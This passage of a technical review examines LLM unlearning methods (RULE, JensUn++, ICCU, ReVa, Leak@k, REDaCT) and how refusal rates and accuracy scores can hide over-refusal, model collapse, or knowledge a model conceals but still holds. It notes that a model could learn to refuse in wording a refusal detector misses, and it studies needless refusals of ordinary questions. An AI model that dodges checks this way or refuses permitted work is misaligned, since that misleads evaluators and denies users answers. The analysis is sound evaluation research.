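With $\beta = 1$, a question has a weight of 0.01 if the answer is 99 times as likely as the refusal, and 0.99 if the refusal is 99 times as likely as the answer. Training therefore concentrates on the retain questions that the model is likely to refuse. The ordinary retain loss rewards the right answer but doesn't specifically penalize refusal.

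The new loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so both can fall together while a third response takes their place. It also protects only the retain questions used in training and questions similar to them. Yuan and colleagues judge forgetting by comparing responses with the true answers, so they do not report the reduction in forgetting as a change in refusal rate.

### Rewarding answers to boundary questions

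The toy model suggests that it would help to train on questions that share everything with the forget questions except what makes them forbidden. Zhang and colleagues call these boundary questions. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each forget question to be about a different well-known person while keeping its structure and length, so a question about Stephen King might become one about J.K. Rowling.

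Their method, RULE, has two stages. The first is ordinary refusal training on forget questions alone, with sentences such as "I don't know the answer about Stephen King". The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses to each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward for a response $y$ is

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[y \in P] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[k(x) \subset y] & \text{for a forget question,} \\ \beta\,\mathbb{1}[y \notin P] + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{ROUGE-L}(y, y^*) > \tau] & \text{for a boundary question.} \end{cases}$$

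Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $P$ is the set of responses that match a list of refusal patterns, $k(x)$ is the name of the person to forget, and $y^*$ is the original model's answer. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and $\tau$ is a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5. This $\beta$ is different from the one in IDK+AP.

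A refusal of a boundary question normally scores 0, a wrong answer scores 0.5, and an answer close to the original model's scores 1. On forget questions, "I don't know the answer about Stephen King" scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0.5. "Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*" also scores 0.5, because it names him. A reply that begins "I'm not certain" and then names both King and the novel scores 1, although it reveals the answer.

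The first stage is necessary because the second learns from differences between responses. One version of the second stage, GRPO, subtracts the average reward for a question from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses to a boundary question are refusals with a reward of 0, and two are good answers with a reward of 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each good answer scores +1.73 and each refusal −0.58. If all eight responses received the same reward, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. This would happen on many forget questions if the model never refused, and on boundary questions if the first stage were so strong that the model refused all of them.

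The RWKU results are again ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with the true answers rather than how often the model refuses. Lower scores are better for forget questions and higher scores for neighbouring questions.

| | Forget questions | Neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| First stage only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 64.2 |
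| GRPO with boundary questions replaced | 19.9 | 23.6 |

The second stage removed much more of the material to be forgotten but did not repair the damage from the first. With GRPO, the neighbouring score fell by another 3.7 points. Using a different learning algorithm, Reinforce++, lowered the forget score by 5.1 points and the neighbouring score by 9.5, so the choice of algorithm also involves a trade-off between forgetting and keeping neighbouring knowledge. RULE did better on a benchmark about the Harry Potter books, where the measure of retained knowledge was 55.2 before training and 55.6 after.

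The last row of the table shows that using the boundary questions weakened forgetting, raising the forget score by 7.8 points, from 19.9 to 27.7, but also raised the neighbouring score by 50.1 points. The comparison is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues replaced the boundary questions with questions from another person's forget set, and describe these replacements both as questions to refuse and as knowledge to retain. If the model was supposed to refuse them, the much lower neighbouring score is unsurprising, but if it was supposed to answer them, it is unclear why they protected neighbouring knowledge so little, since they were also questions about a real person.

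Much of the collapsed model's output was probably gibberish, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model refusing everything. They had a language model rate its responses to forget questions from 1 to 5 for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness. The scores were apparently rescaled so that the lowest possible is 20, and the collapsed model averaged 25.4. Fluent refusals should have raised that average, since they should score well on readability at least. The 50-point gain may therefore have come largely from keeping the model coherent.

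The RULE paper also offers a theorem that RULE makes fewer refusal errors than refusal training alone. But the theorem compares only upper bounds on the two error rates, which doesn't prove that RULE's actual rate is lower. The bound for refusal training alone assumes the worst case, in which the model refuses every retain question. The first-stage model was far from that case, with a neighbouring score of 77.4.

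### Matching the original model

Peleg and colleagues' JensUn++ keeps JensUn's target for retain questions, which is the original model's probabilities. If the original model would have answered a retain question, a refusal moves the new model away from that target. Matching those probabilities also preserves the original model's mistakes, since the method doesn't use the correct answers.

JensUn++ puts half the weight on the first token of each response and spreads the other half over the remaining tokens. A refusal usually differs from an answer at the first token, and once the model has begun with "Unfortunately", the probabilities it would have given the answer's later words hardly matter.

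It also adjusts the balance between the two losses during training. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the forget and retain gradients at the output scores, JensUn++ multiplies the forget loss by

$$\frac{\lVert g_r \rVert}{\lVert g_f \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. This makes the two gradients about equal in size before the fixed weights $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_R$ apply, so the ratio of those weights directly sets how hard each side pushes. (The adjustment is off while either loss is near zero, as the retain loss is at the very start.) Finally, JensUn++ pairs forget and retain examples of the same form, so that a fill-in-the-blank forget item comes with a fill-in-the-blank retain item and the form can't serve as a cue for refusal.

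JensUn++ also produces more coherent refusals than JensUn. It trains the model towards a sentence that the original model already uses when asked about things that don't exist, such as "I am unable to verify this information". JensUn's target has no natural ending. After Peleg and colleagues removed four topics in turn from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 77.2% of responses to forget questions were gibberish with JensUn, and none were with JensUn++.

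In the same test, the model trained with JensUn++ also forgot more of the target facts than the one trained with JensUn, and kept more of its other knowledge. It still revealed 3% of the target facts under at least one wording, compared with 14% for JensUn. Average retain accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.6% with JensUn++ and to 50.0% with JensUn.

JensUn++ still involves a trade-off between forgetting and retain accuracy. In Peleg and colleagues' tests on the Challenger topic, higher learning rates improved forgetting but lowered retain accuracy for every method, though JensUn++ had the best combinations of the two. Removing all four topics at once, rather than one after another, kept retain accuracy closer to the original, between 1.8 points below and 0.6 above across three models, but left up to 10% of the facts targeted for removal recoverable.

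Peleg and colleagues don't report any of these results as refusal rates, and accuracy scores could fail to reflect many needless refusals. On the questions closest to the forgotten topics, the original Llama model answered only 44.0% correctly, and JensUn++ answered 38.7% correctly. The percentages suggest that the set has 75 questions, in which case the difference would be four questions. A model could refuse every question that the original got wrong, more than half of the set, without losing any accuracy.

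### Who writes the boundary questions

Researchers who design a method often also decide what counts as a neighbouring question, in both training and testing. A good result may then show only that the model learned the cases they thought of.

JensUn's 4.2% refusal rate is closer to a best case than to an estimate for unfamiliar questions, because JensUn had trained on the 400 questions in that test as retain questions, and only the paraphrases were new. The study also has 100 retain questions about events it kept out of training, such as Apollo 17 and Mount Vesuvius, but it reports only accuracy for those.

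RULE's test is more independent because its neighbouring questions come from RWKU, an earlier benchmark, although some of the same researchers built it. But RULE's training questions are narrow. Swapping the name in a question teaches the model to decide by name, the same rule that let a keyword search do so well on TOFU. Swapping names also can't produce a boundary question when the model must forget some facts about a person and keep others, as two of Peleg and colleagues' topics require. For one of them, a model must forget Steve Jobs's medical history but keep everything else about him, and a question about J.K. Rowling wouldn't help it do that.

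RULE's reward uses a pattern list to detect refusals. The patterns are broad enough that "not" followed anywhere later by "information" counts as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that the list agreed with human labels in over 95% of sampled cases, but training rewards the model for avoiding these patterns on boundary questions. The model could learn to refuse in words that the list misses, and over-refusal measured with the same list would then appear to fall. Human readers or a different detector should check the final model.

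Language models can supply more varied neighbouring topics. In *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026) use one to generate concepts close to the forget topic but outside it. A model that forgets Harry Potter should still be able to discuss *Fantastic Beasts*, and one that forgets how to build cyberweapons should still be able to explain computer security. They also convert all the training data into questions and answers, so the model can't tell forget and retain examples apart by their format. But they created both the training data and the evaluation sets they added for neighbouring topics, so a model could score well by learning what they count as a neighbour.

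Peleg and colleagues come closest to testing the boundary between questions a model should refuse and questions it should answer. They sort retain questions into 16 tiers by distance from the forgotten topic. For the Challenger disaster, the nearest tier covers other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, and the farthest tiers cover distant subjects. They train on half of the questions in the nearest 11 tiers, then test on the other half and on the last five tiers. This split tests whether good behaviour extends to topics farther from the forget set, which is easier than extending it to closer ones because distant questions share fewer features with the forget set.

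In one experiment, they tested the other direction by training models with retain questions from only the second to sixth tiers, then asking them new questions. On those tiers, JensUn's accuracy was 36.0%, the same as the original model's. On the nearest tier, accuracy fell from 44.0% to zero for both JensUn and JensUn++. A test limited to the tiers used in training would have found no harm from JensUn, even though the model could no longer answer any test questions about the shuttle's other flights and history.

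With the full training set, which includes the nearest tier, JensUn++ kept most of its accuracy on that tier, and both methods forgot the Challenger facts more thoroughly than before. Better boundary questions improved both retention and forgetting, which a change of learning rate would not be expected to do. But the added questions were of the same kind that the model had failed. To test whether a method has learned the boundary, researchers would have to leave some of the nearest kinds of question out of training, preferably have someone else write them, and count refusals before and after unlearning.

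## How can refusal rates hide a loss of capability?

A model that refused every forget question and answered everything else with gibberish would have 100% coverage and an over-refusal rate of zero. It would therefore score perfectly on Youden's index, F1 and expected cost, even though it would be useless. The scores would be the same if it gave fluent but wrong answers to retain questions, because a refusal rate only measures whether the model refuses.

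### Accuracy after unlearning

Accuracy on retain questions reveals this kind of damage. The table shows Pan and Wang's results for Qwen3-14B after all three WMDP deletion requests. NPO is negative preference optimisation. O³ trains a small add-on to the model for each request and applies it more strongly to questions closer to the forget material.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
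|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6% | 57.9% | 59.1% | 74.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.5% | 27.8% | 23.7% | 23.9% |
| NPO | 26.3% | 27.1% | 24.4% | 25.1% |
| RMU | 46.1% | 42.5% | 39.9% | 59.9% |
| LUNAR | 44.8% | 41.7% | 38.5% | 61.2% |
| O³ | 25.6% | 26.7% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| ICCU | 27.1% | 26.5% | 26.6% | 73.1% |

Gradient ascent has the best biology result here, cutting accuracy from 79.6% to 25.5%, but it also cuts MMLU accuracy from 74.7% to 23.9%. The model now does about as well as guessing on both biology and general knowledge. Pan and Wang give no refusal rate for gradient ascent. If they scored the model in the usual way, by taking the highest-scoring letter as its answer, it could not refuse. Its over-refusal rate would then be zero, which would be correct but would not help detect the damage.

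Raw accuracy also understates the milder losses, because random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. O³'s MMLU score is 83% of the original model's, but its margin over guessing is only 74% of the original model's, compared with 97% for ICCU.

The results for LUNAR, which steers a model towards refusing forget questions, are harder to interpret. It lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU accuracy from 60.6% to 27.8%. The refusals may have spread to ordinary questions, so that the model would have declined most of MMLU if it could write its own replies. Or the training may have damaged the model, so that it would have written nonsense. In both cases, the score would be near 25% when the model has to choose between four letters.

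### Splitting accuracy into refusals and wrong answers

When a test does record refusals, accuracy on retain questions has two sources:

$$A = (1 - O)\,a + O\,g.$$

Here $O$ is the over-refusal rate, $a$ is the accuracy on the questions the model answered, and $g$ is the average credit for a refused question. The credit is 0 if the evaluator marks refusals as wrong and 0.25 if the evaluator replaces them with random guesses among four options.

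Suppose that unlearning lowers retain accuracy from 80% to 60%, counting refusals as wrong. One model could refuse a quarter of the questions and answer the rest as well as before ($0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.60$). Another could refuse nothing and get 40% of the questions wrong. Both have the same accuracy, but the second has the lower over-refusal rate even though it is the one that has lost ability.

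The value of $a$ can mislead too, because models don't refuse at random. If the original model got 60 questions out of 100 right and the new one refuses 20 of the others, its accuracy on answered questions rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%, although it hasn't learned anything. The fix is to compare both models on the same questions:

$$A_0 - A = O\,(r_0 - g) + (1 - O)\,(a_0 - a),$$

where $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy on all the questions, $r_0$ its accuracy on those the new model refuses, and $a_0$ its accuracy on those the new model answers. The first term is the cost of refusals and the second is the loss of ability. Calculating them requires results for individual questions, which few studies publish.

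### Checking ICCU's accuracy

ICCU is a good test of the formula because it is a filter and doesn't change the model behind it. The second term should therefore be zero, and the refusal rate should determine the accuracy. The predictions below assume that refused questions get a credit of 0.25 and that the original model was equally accurate on refused and answered questions.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
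|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, predicted | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.266 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3-14B, reported | 0.271 | 0.265 | 0.266 | 0.731 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, predicted | 0.264 | 0.255 | 0.267 | 0.595 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reported | 0.256 | 0.254 | 0.275 | 0.606 |

Pan and Wang describe the scoring method only for the version of ICCU that produces a verdict and an answer in a single call. In that version, the model can pick a fifth option, E, for questions that match a rule. They replace each E with a random choice from A to D. The close match in the table suggests that they scored the separate filter the same way.

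ICCU's near-chance accuracy on WMDP is not independent evidence that the method works. The filter refuses 96% of biology questions and the evaluator turns each refusal into a guess, so accuracy would be about 27% whatever the model knows. A reader could easily mistake the high refusal rate and the low accuracy for two separate findings. For gradient ascent or RMU, accuracy is a separate measurement because those methods change the answers themselves.

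The random guesses also add noise. ICCU refused about 389 of the 408 chemistry questions, and random guesses on that many would typically move the score about two percentage points up or down. The gap between ICCU's 26.6% in chemistry and gradient ascent's 23.7% therefore means very little.

Noise can't explain the mismatch for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU. The reported 60.6% is 1.1 points above the prediction, or about 150 questions, while guesses on the 430 or so refused questions would typically move the score by less than 0.1 points. The reported figure is also exactly the original model's accuracy. By the formula, $r_0$ would have to be 0.25 for the refusals not to have lowered accuracy, which means the original model was only guessing on the questions that ICCU refused. The same calculation for Qwen3-14B gives an $r_0$ of about 0.73. Such a large difference is hard to believe, since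 the same kind of distance check selects the candidates for refusal in both models. A simpler explanation is that Pan and Wang scored refused MMLU questions by the original model's answers in this one case. If so, the table omits a loss of about one point from needless refusals.

The formula also works for free-text scores. On TOFU, Pan and Wang measure ROUGE-L, the word overlap with the true answer, and ICCU's refusals ("I don't know.") get almost no credit. Dividing the retain score by the share of questions answered gives the average overlap on answered questions. For Llama-2-7B this is 0.969 at all three forget levels, so refusals account for all the variation in ICCU's retain score between levels. Some of those refusals are correct, because the two larger retain sets appear to include forgotten authors. The fine-tuned model without a filter scores only 0.951. A filter can't improve the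 answers it lets through, so the two results probably come from different prompts or settings.

When a study doesn't report a refusal rate, the formula can still limit what the rate could be. At the 10% level with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LUNAR's retain score is 0.792, compared with 0.946 before unlearning. If refusals scored zero and the quality of LUNAR's answers didn't change, it refused about 16% of retain questions. If it refused none, the whole drop is lost ability. The drop could also be a combination of refusals and lost ability.

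### Adding an "I don't know" option

A multiple-choice test can record refusals if it includes an option for them. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the WMDP biology questions, always in position E. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and related methods picked it far more often than other models. They were also the worst at answering general-knowledge questions, so their "I don't know" answers may not be real admissions of ignorance.

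Gu and colleagues then replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. A model that picked E because it lacked the knowledge to answer should have stopped picking it. The gradient-ascent models kept picking it about as often as before.

A third version of the test placed the special option at random among the five positions. NPO picked "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time. For SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the rates were 20.77% and 19.87%. All four rates are close to the 20% expected from a model that always picks E, since the special option is E in about one question out of five. With about 1,273 questions, the 1.6-point gap between NPO's two rates could be due to chance.

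The cause seems to be damage to the model's output probabilities. Gu and colleagues found that gradient ascent and NPO put very high scores on a few tokens, many of them rare or irrelevant to the question, and pushed the correct answer far down. They argue that this skew makes the models favour E over A, B, C and D.

A study that counted choices of E as refusals would therefore report high coverage for a broken model. Results on the retain questions should reveal the mistake, because a model that picks E regardless of the question will also pick it on MMLU. But Gu and colleagues added option E only to forget questions, so they had to rely on the irrelevant sentence and the shuffled positions to detect it.

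The "I don't know" option can also miss genuine refusals. After RMU and then refusal training, a model declined 63.41% of free-text questions but chose the option on only 19.26% of multiple-choice ones. Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, steers the activations of an RMU model towards those that produce a refusal. A model treated with ReVa refused 60.86% of free-text questions but chose the option on only 7.18% of multiple-choice ones. A low rate on the multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model won't refuse in conversation.

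Nobody has run the irrelevant-sentence test on ICCU's single-call version, which also puts its refusal option in position E. With Qwen3-14B, that version refused only 2.8% of MMLU questions, but the option appears only when a question passes the distance check, so the low rate doesn't rule out a general tendency to pick E. In the separate test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 5.0% of MMLU questions and 98.8% of biology questions passed the check. If the shares were similar for Qwen3-14B, it picked E on about 56% of the MMLU questions and 92% of the biology questions that offered the option. The content of the question clearly matters, but position could still account for some of the refusals.

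A damaged model can pass other measures of retained ability just as easily. Gu and colleagues' main table has two retain-side columns, and neither checks that the model still knows anything. One is the share of cases in which a model, asked whether its own earlier answer was reasonable, replies "yes". A model that replied "yes" to everything would score 100%. The other measures resistance to misleading examples by comparing accuracy after normal worked examples with accuracy after examples in which the correct answer is always A. A model that guessed at random would do equally well in both cases, so it would also score 100%.

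They do measure capability elsewhere, with an instruction-following test, MMLU, and a count of correct answers to general-knowledge questions. It was the count that revealed the gradient-ascent models' loss of capability. But the count can also fall because a model refuses too much, as they point out, so it needs to be read alongside a refusal rate.

### Letting the model write its answer

Scoring by letter compares only the four answer letters, so one of them scores highest even if a damaged model's most likely next token is a stray symbol. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one treated with NPO and one with RMU. On a WMDP question, both gave their highest score to D, a wrong answer, which counts as successful forgetting. When they had to write a reply to the question, both produced nonsense.

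Nonsense in response to a forget question may be tolerable, but the same breakdown could also affect answers to other questions. To find out, Fan and colleagues compared 12 unlearning methods on multiple-choice utility tests (MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA) and free-form ones. The free-form tests were IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must work through in writing.

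NPO and RMU did about equally well on the multiple-choice tests, but NPO did much worse than RMU on the free-form ones. TAR, a version of RMU designed to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, also reduced free-form performance much more than RMU did. A study that used only MMLU would have missed both losses. In Pan and Wang's experiments, by contrast, NPO's damage was obvious from MMLU alone, perhaps because they applied NPO three times in a row, once for each deletion request.

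Multiple-choice tests can also make a method look worse than it is. DPO trains a model to prefer refusals on forget questions, and on MMLU it did not clearly beat NPO and related methods. Fan and colleagues think this is why researchers have seen no advantage in DPO. But on IFEval and GSM8K, the DPO-trained model scored close to the original model. Whether training a model to refuse looks more or less harmful than gradient ascent can therefore depend on the test.

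Free-form scores still don't show why a model failed. IDK+AP, which combines refusal training with a loss that protects normal answers, kept much less utility than DPO. Fan and colleagues think IDK+AP's loss function raises the probability of refusal too aggressively. If they are right, some of the lost points on GSM8K could come from needless refusals rather than bad arithmetic, but GSM8K marks both as failures. Their free-form measure of forgetting has the same problem. It checks whether a response supports the original model's answer, and a low score counts as forgetting. A refusal and a string of nonsense should both score low, so a method can do well on this measure by breaking the model's ability to write.

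### Sorting every response

An evaluator can remove the remaining ambiguity by sorting responses into several categories. *REDaCT* does this for forget questions from R-TOFU, the version of TOFU for models that write out their reasoning. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first identifies answers that leak the forgotten facts, then sorts the rest into coherent refusals, hallucinations (invented facts) and reasoning collapse (incoherent text).

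The published refusal rates are percentages of the responses that didn't leak the answer, not of all forget questions. The study's refusal-training baseline, which fine-tunes the model on reasoned "I don't know" responses, has published rates of 74.1%, 12.5% and 42.4% at the three forget levels. As percentages of all forget questions, these are 50%, 4% and 7%. The 42.4% at the 10% level comes from 28 refusals among the 66 responses that didn't leak the answer, while the other 334 responses revealed it.

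The next table converts the results for the 5% level, which has 200 questions, into shares of all responses. R²MU is an unlearning method for reasoning models that pushes the internal representations of their reasoning steps towards random vectors. REDaCT stops the reasoning when a detector flags a leak and steers what follows towards a refusal.

| | Leaked | Invented | Refused | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
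| Gradient ascent | 75.5% | 23% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Refusal training | 68% | 12.5% | 4% | 15.5% |
| R²MU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| REDaCT | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

R²MU and REDaCT both have a perfect score for keeping forgotten facts out of the final answer, but R²MU achieves it by never producing a readable response. Refusal training is meant to teach a model to refuse, yet the trained model gives almost four times as many incoherent responses as refusals. REDaCT's results call for some caution because the Claude model that judged the responses also labelled the leaks in REDaCT's training data. As a check, the study compares Claude's judgements with GPT-4o's.

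*REDaCT* sorts only responses to forget questions. For the questions a model should still answer, it combines four measures, including word overlap with the true answer and a penalty for repetitive text, into one utility score. At the 5% level, R²MU's score fell from 0.787 before unlearning to 0.566, a large drop, but the score doesn't show whether R²MU also made the model refuse, invent answers or collapse on these questions.

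For retain questions, the categories would be correct, wrong, refused and incoherent. Evaluators should also sort the original model's responses to the same questions, since it makes mistakes and may decline some questions for safety reasons. They can then count how many responses moved from one category to another. A move from correct to refused is a needless refusal, while a move from correct to wrong or incoherent is a loss of capability. A move from wrong to refused raises the over-refusal rate without lowering accuracy, and some users would consider it an improvement.

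## Does a high refusal rate show that the knowledge is gone?

No, because a model can refuse a question and still hold the answer, which may come out when someone asks differently. Whether the model refuses and whether it holds the answer are separate facts, and they can combine in four ways:

| | Still holds the answer | No longer holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Concealed knowledge | Accurate admission of ignorance |
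| Does not refuse | Leaked answer | Guess, invention or gibberish |

The refusal rate is the share of questions in the top row. It doesn't show how many of those questions fall in each column.

Chen and colleagues measured both refusal and knowledge on the same 120 questions about invented people, using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. They recorded whether the model replied exactly "I don't know." They also made it choose one of four letters, with no option to refuse. The counts below are calculated from their percentages. FASD is their unlearning method.

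| | Refused, right letter | Refused, wrong letter | Did not refuse, right letter | Did not refuse, wrong letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 77 | 43 |
| Original model, told to say "I don't know" | 52 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| Original model, activations steered towards refusal | 50 | 61 | 5 | 4 |
| FASD | 14 | 70 | 5 | 31 |

FASD, the only one of the three models that underwent unlearning, has the lowest refusal rate (70%). The instructed model (100%) and the steered model (92.5%) refuse more often, but they have the same weights as the original, so none of its knowledge has been removed.

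The letters are imperfect evidence too. Guessing alone would get about 30 of the 120 right, so some of the correct choices are luck. Models also chose some wrong letters despite retaining the relevant knowledge. The instructed model has the same knowledge as the original, yet it chose correctly only 52 times, compared with the original's 77, presumably because the instruction to refuse interfered. A low score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than a high score is of knowledge.

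### Asking whether the model is sure

Gu and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing when the user asks again. They compared nine unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, mainly with Zephyr-7B and partly with Llama-3-8B. Five of the methods belong to the gradient-ascent family. Three scramble what the model computes on the text it is meant to forget: RMU, a variant called BLUR designed to better protect other knowledge, and ME+GD, which makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible. The ninth, IDK+AP, trains the model to refuse.

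On Zephyr-7B, IDK+AP produced a fairly high refusal rate, but the model still did well on the same material in multiple-choice form. Exact figures are available for a second model, which the paper calls Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another. IDK+AP raised that model's refusal rate from 5.9% to 15.0%, while its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%. The training changed how the model replied to some questions but left almost all the knowledge in place.

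To measure the stability of refusals, Gu and colleagues took every question that a model had refused and asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model had to reply yes or no. Refusal consistency is the share of first refusals that the model keeps up:

$$K = \frac{\text{questions refused in both rounds}}{\text{questions refused in the first round}}.$$

The two-round refusal rate is the first refusal rate multiplied by $K$.

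| | Refusal rate | Refusal consistency | Two-round refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.85% | 83% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 14% | 0.19% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 76% | 6.64% |
| ME+GD | 3.58% | 87% | 3.10% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41% | 41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 75% | 45.42% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 98% | 63.00% |

The last three rows have almost the same refusal rate after one question, but after the follow-up, the highest rate is more than twice the lowest.

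The fall from 63.41% to 26.17% doesn't show that knowledge came back, because the model never has to give an answer in this test. A reply of "yes" counts as keeping the refusal, and "no" counts as dropping it. RMU had also removed most of the knowledge before the refusal training began, so on many questions the model may have had no correct answer left to reveal.

The wording of the refusals may also have hurt refusal training. The ten stock refusals that Gu and colleagues prepared for IDK+AP include "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which is not a claim of ignorance. A model that had refused on those grounds could truthfully answer no when asked if it was sure it didn't know.

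High consistency doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either. Gu and colleagues applied ReVa to a model that had not been through RMU. With one choice of layer, the model kept up 98% of its refusals, yet its multiple-choice accuracy was 64.4%, almost the same as the original model's 64.7%. The 98% is imprecise because the model refused only about 20 questions. Refusal consistency helps in judging what a user would experience, but it still measures only behaviour.

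### How ReVa makes refusals more stable

ReVa, short for refusal-vector alignment, works like RMU but replaces its random target for the activations on forget text with a vector $r$ that represents refusal. It minimises the average of

$$\frac{1}{L(x)} \sum_{t} \lVert M_w(t; x) - c\,r \rVert^2,$$

where $M_w(t;x)$ is the activation at token $t$ of text $x$, $L(x)$ is the number of tokens and $c$ sets the length of the target.

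Gu and colleagues wrote 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular private individual. They gave these to a model already treated with RMU, along with instructions to admit ignorance, and recorded its activations just before it began to reply. The average of these activations over the 20 questions is the refusal vector, $r$. ReVa then trains a small part of one layer for up to 150 steps, with a heavily weighted second loss that penalizes changes to activations on Wikipedia text. Training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

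After RMU and ReVa, Zephyr-7B got 30.6% of the biology questions right, down from 64.7%, and its MMLU score fell by only about one point. The drop in biology accuracy came from RMU, since ReVa alone, applied at its best layer, left accuracy at 64.7% and the refusal rate at 2.4%. Gu and colleagues call this second result superficial refusal, but on these figures the model hardly refused.

The accuracy of 30.6% is therefore the evidence that most of the knowledge is gone. Guessing on 1,273 questions would usually give a score within 2.4 points of 25%, so 30.6% is a little too high for pure guessing. The model may have kept some knowledge, or the wording of the options may give some answers away.

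ReVa's refusal rate also fell in a longer test with repeated, reworded follow-up questions, from 64.0% in the first round to 51.5%, 41.2%, 31.8% and finally 25.5%, a relative drop of roughly a fifth each round. Gu and colleagues concede that ReVa doesn't remove the risk in long conversations, and they describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for honest unlearning. They also acknowledge that they tested only WMDP, did not study attempts to retrain the knowledge into the model, and left multiple-choice behaviour largely unsolved.

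### Comparing the true answer with false ones

A more direct test measures the probability that the model gives to the true answer, whether or not it would ever write it. On its own, this number can mislead in the same way as a refusal rate. Suppose a model originally gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and a plausible false answer 0.05. Refusal training then makes it refuse 99% of the time and changes nothing else, so the two probabilities fall to 0.008 and 0.0005. The true answer has become 100 times less likely but is still 16 times as likely as the false one.

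In general, if $\rho$ is the probability of a refusal and training leaves everything else alone, then

$$p_w(y \mid x) = (1-\rho)\,p_0(y \mid x)$$

for every answer $y$, where $p_0$ is the original model's probability. The factor $1-\rho$ cancels when we divide the probability of the true answer by that of a false one. The ratio therefore reveals knowledge that a refusal conceals.

Forced-choice accuracy is a simple version of this comparison. The evaluator checks only whether the model ranks the correct answer letter above the other three, so a habit of refusing can't by itself lower the score. This test revealed the knowledge that remained after IDK+AP. But a damaged model's preference for one letter, or an instruction to refuse, can still distort the score.

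A score well below 25% is also a warning sign. A model that always ranked the true answer last would have a forced-choice accuracy of zero, but anyone who knew this could recover every answer by picking the option it ranked last. If a fact has been forgotten, the true answer's rank should be random. Chen and colleagues therefore record the true answer's rank among the four options and repeat each question with the correct option in each position.

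### Sampling many responses

Refusal rates usually come from one response per question, but users can try again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the most revealing of $k$ responses. If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are scores for how fully each response gives away the true answer, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Bigr].$$

When each score is either 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one of the $k$ responses leaks the answer. A model that refused 99% of the time and otherwise answered correctly would leak the answers to about 72% of questions if the user asked each one 128 times, since $1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 0.72$.

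Drawing exactly $k$ responses gives a noisy estimate, so Reisizadeh and colleagues draw $n = 200$. If $c$ of them leak, the share of all possible groups of $k$ that contain at least one leak is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

They tested a small Llama model on TOFU, with a separate language model judging whether each response implied the true answer. None of the methods in the table below is refusal training. BLUR-NPO is a relative of NPO, and the last row is their own method, which repeatedly samples the model during training and adds any leaked answers to the forget set. (They call it RULE, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method of the same name.)

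| | 1 response | 8 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| Leak@k's own method | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Given the second row, Reisizadeh and colleagues go too far in concluding that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, yet it "leaked" the answer to 62% of the questions within 128 tries. Some are lucky guesses, since an author's genre or a parent's job is not hard to guess. Others may be errors by the judge. Wrongly flagging 1% of harmless responses could alone produce a score of about 0.72 at 128 tries.

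The relevant measure is the distance from the retrained model. With 128 responses, NPO scores 0.123 above the retrained model and the original model scores 0.264 above it, so nearly half of the excess remains. With a single response, about a third remains. Sampling more responses therefore reveals knowledge that a single response understates, though far less than the raw score of 0.745 suggests.

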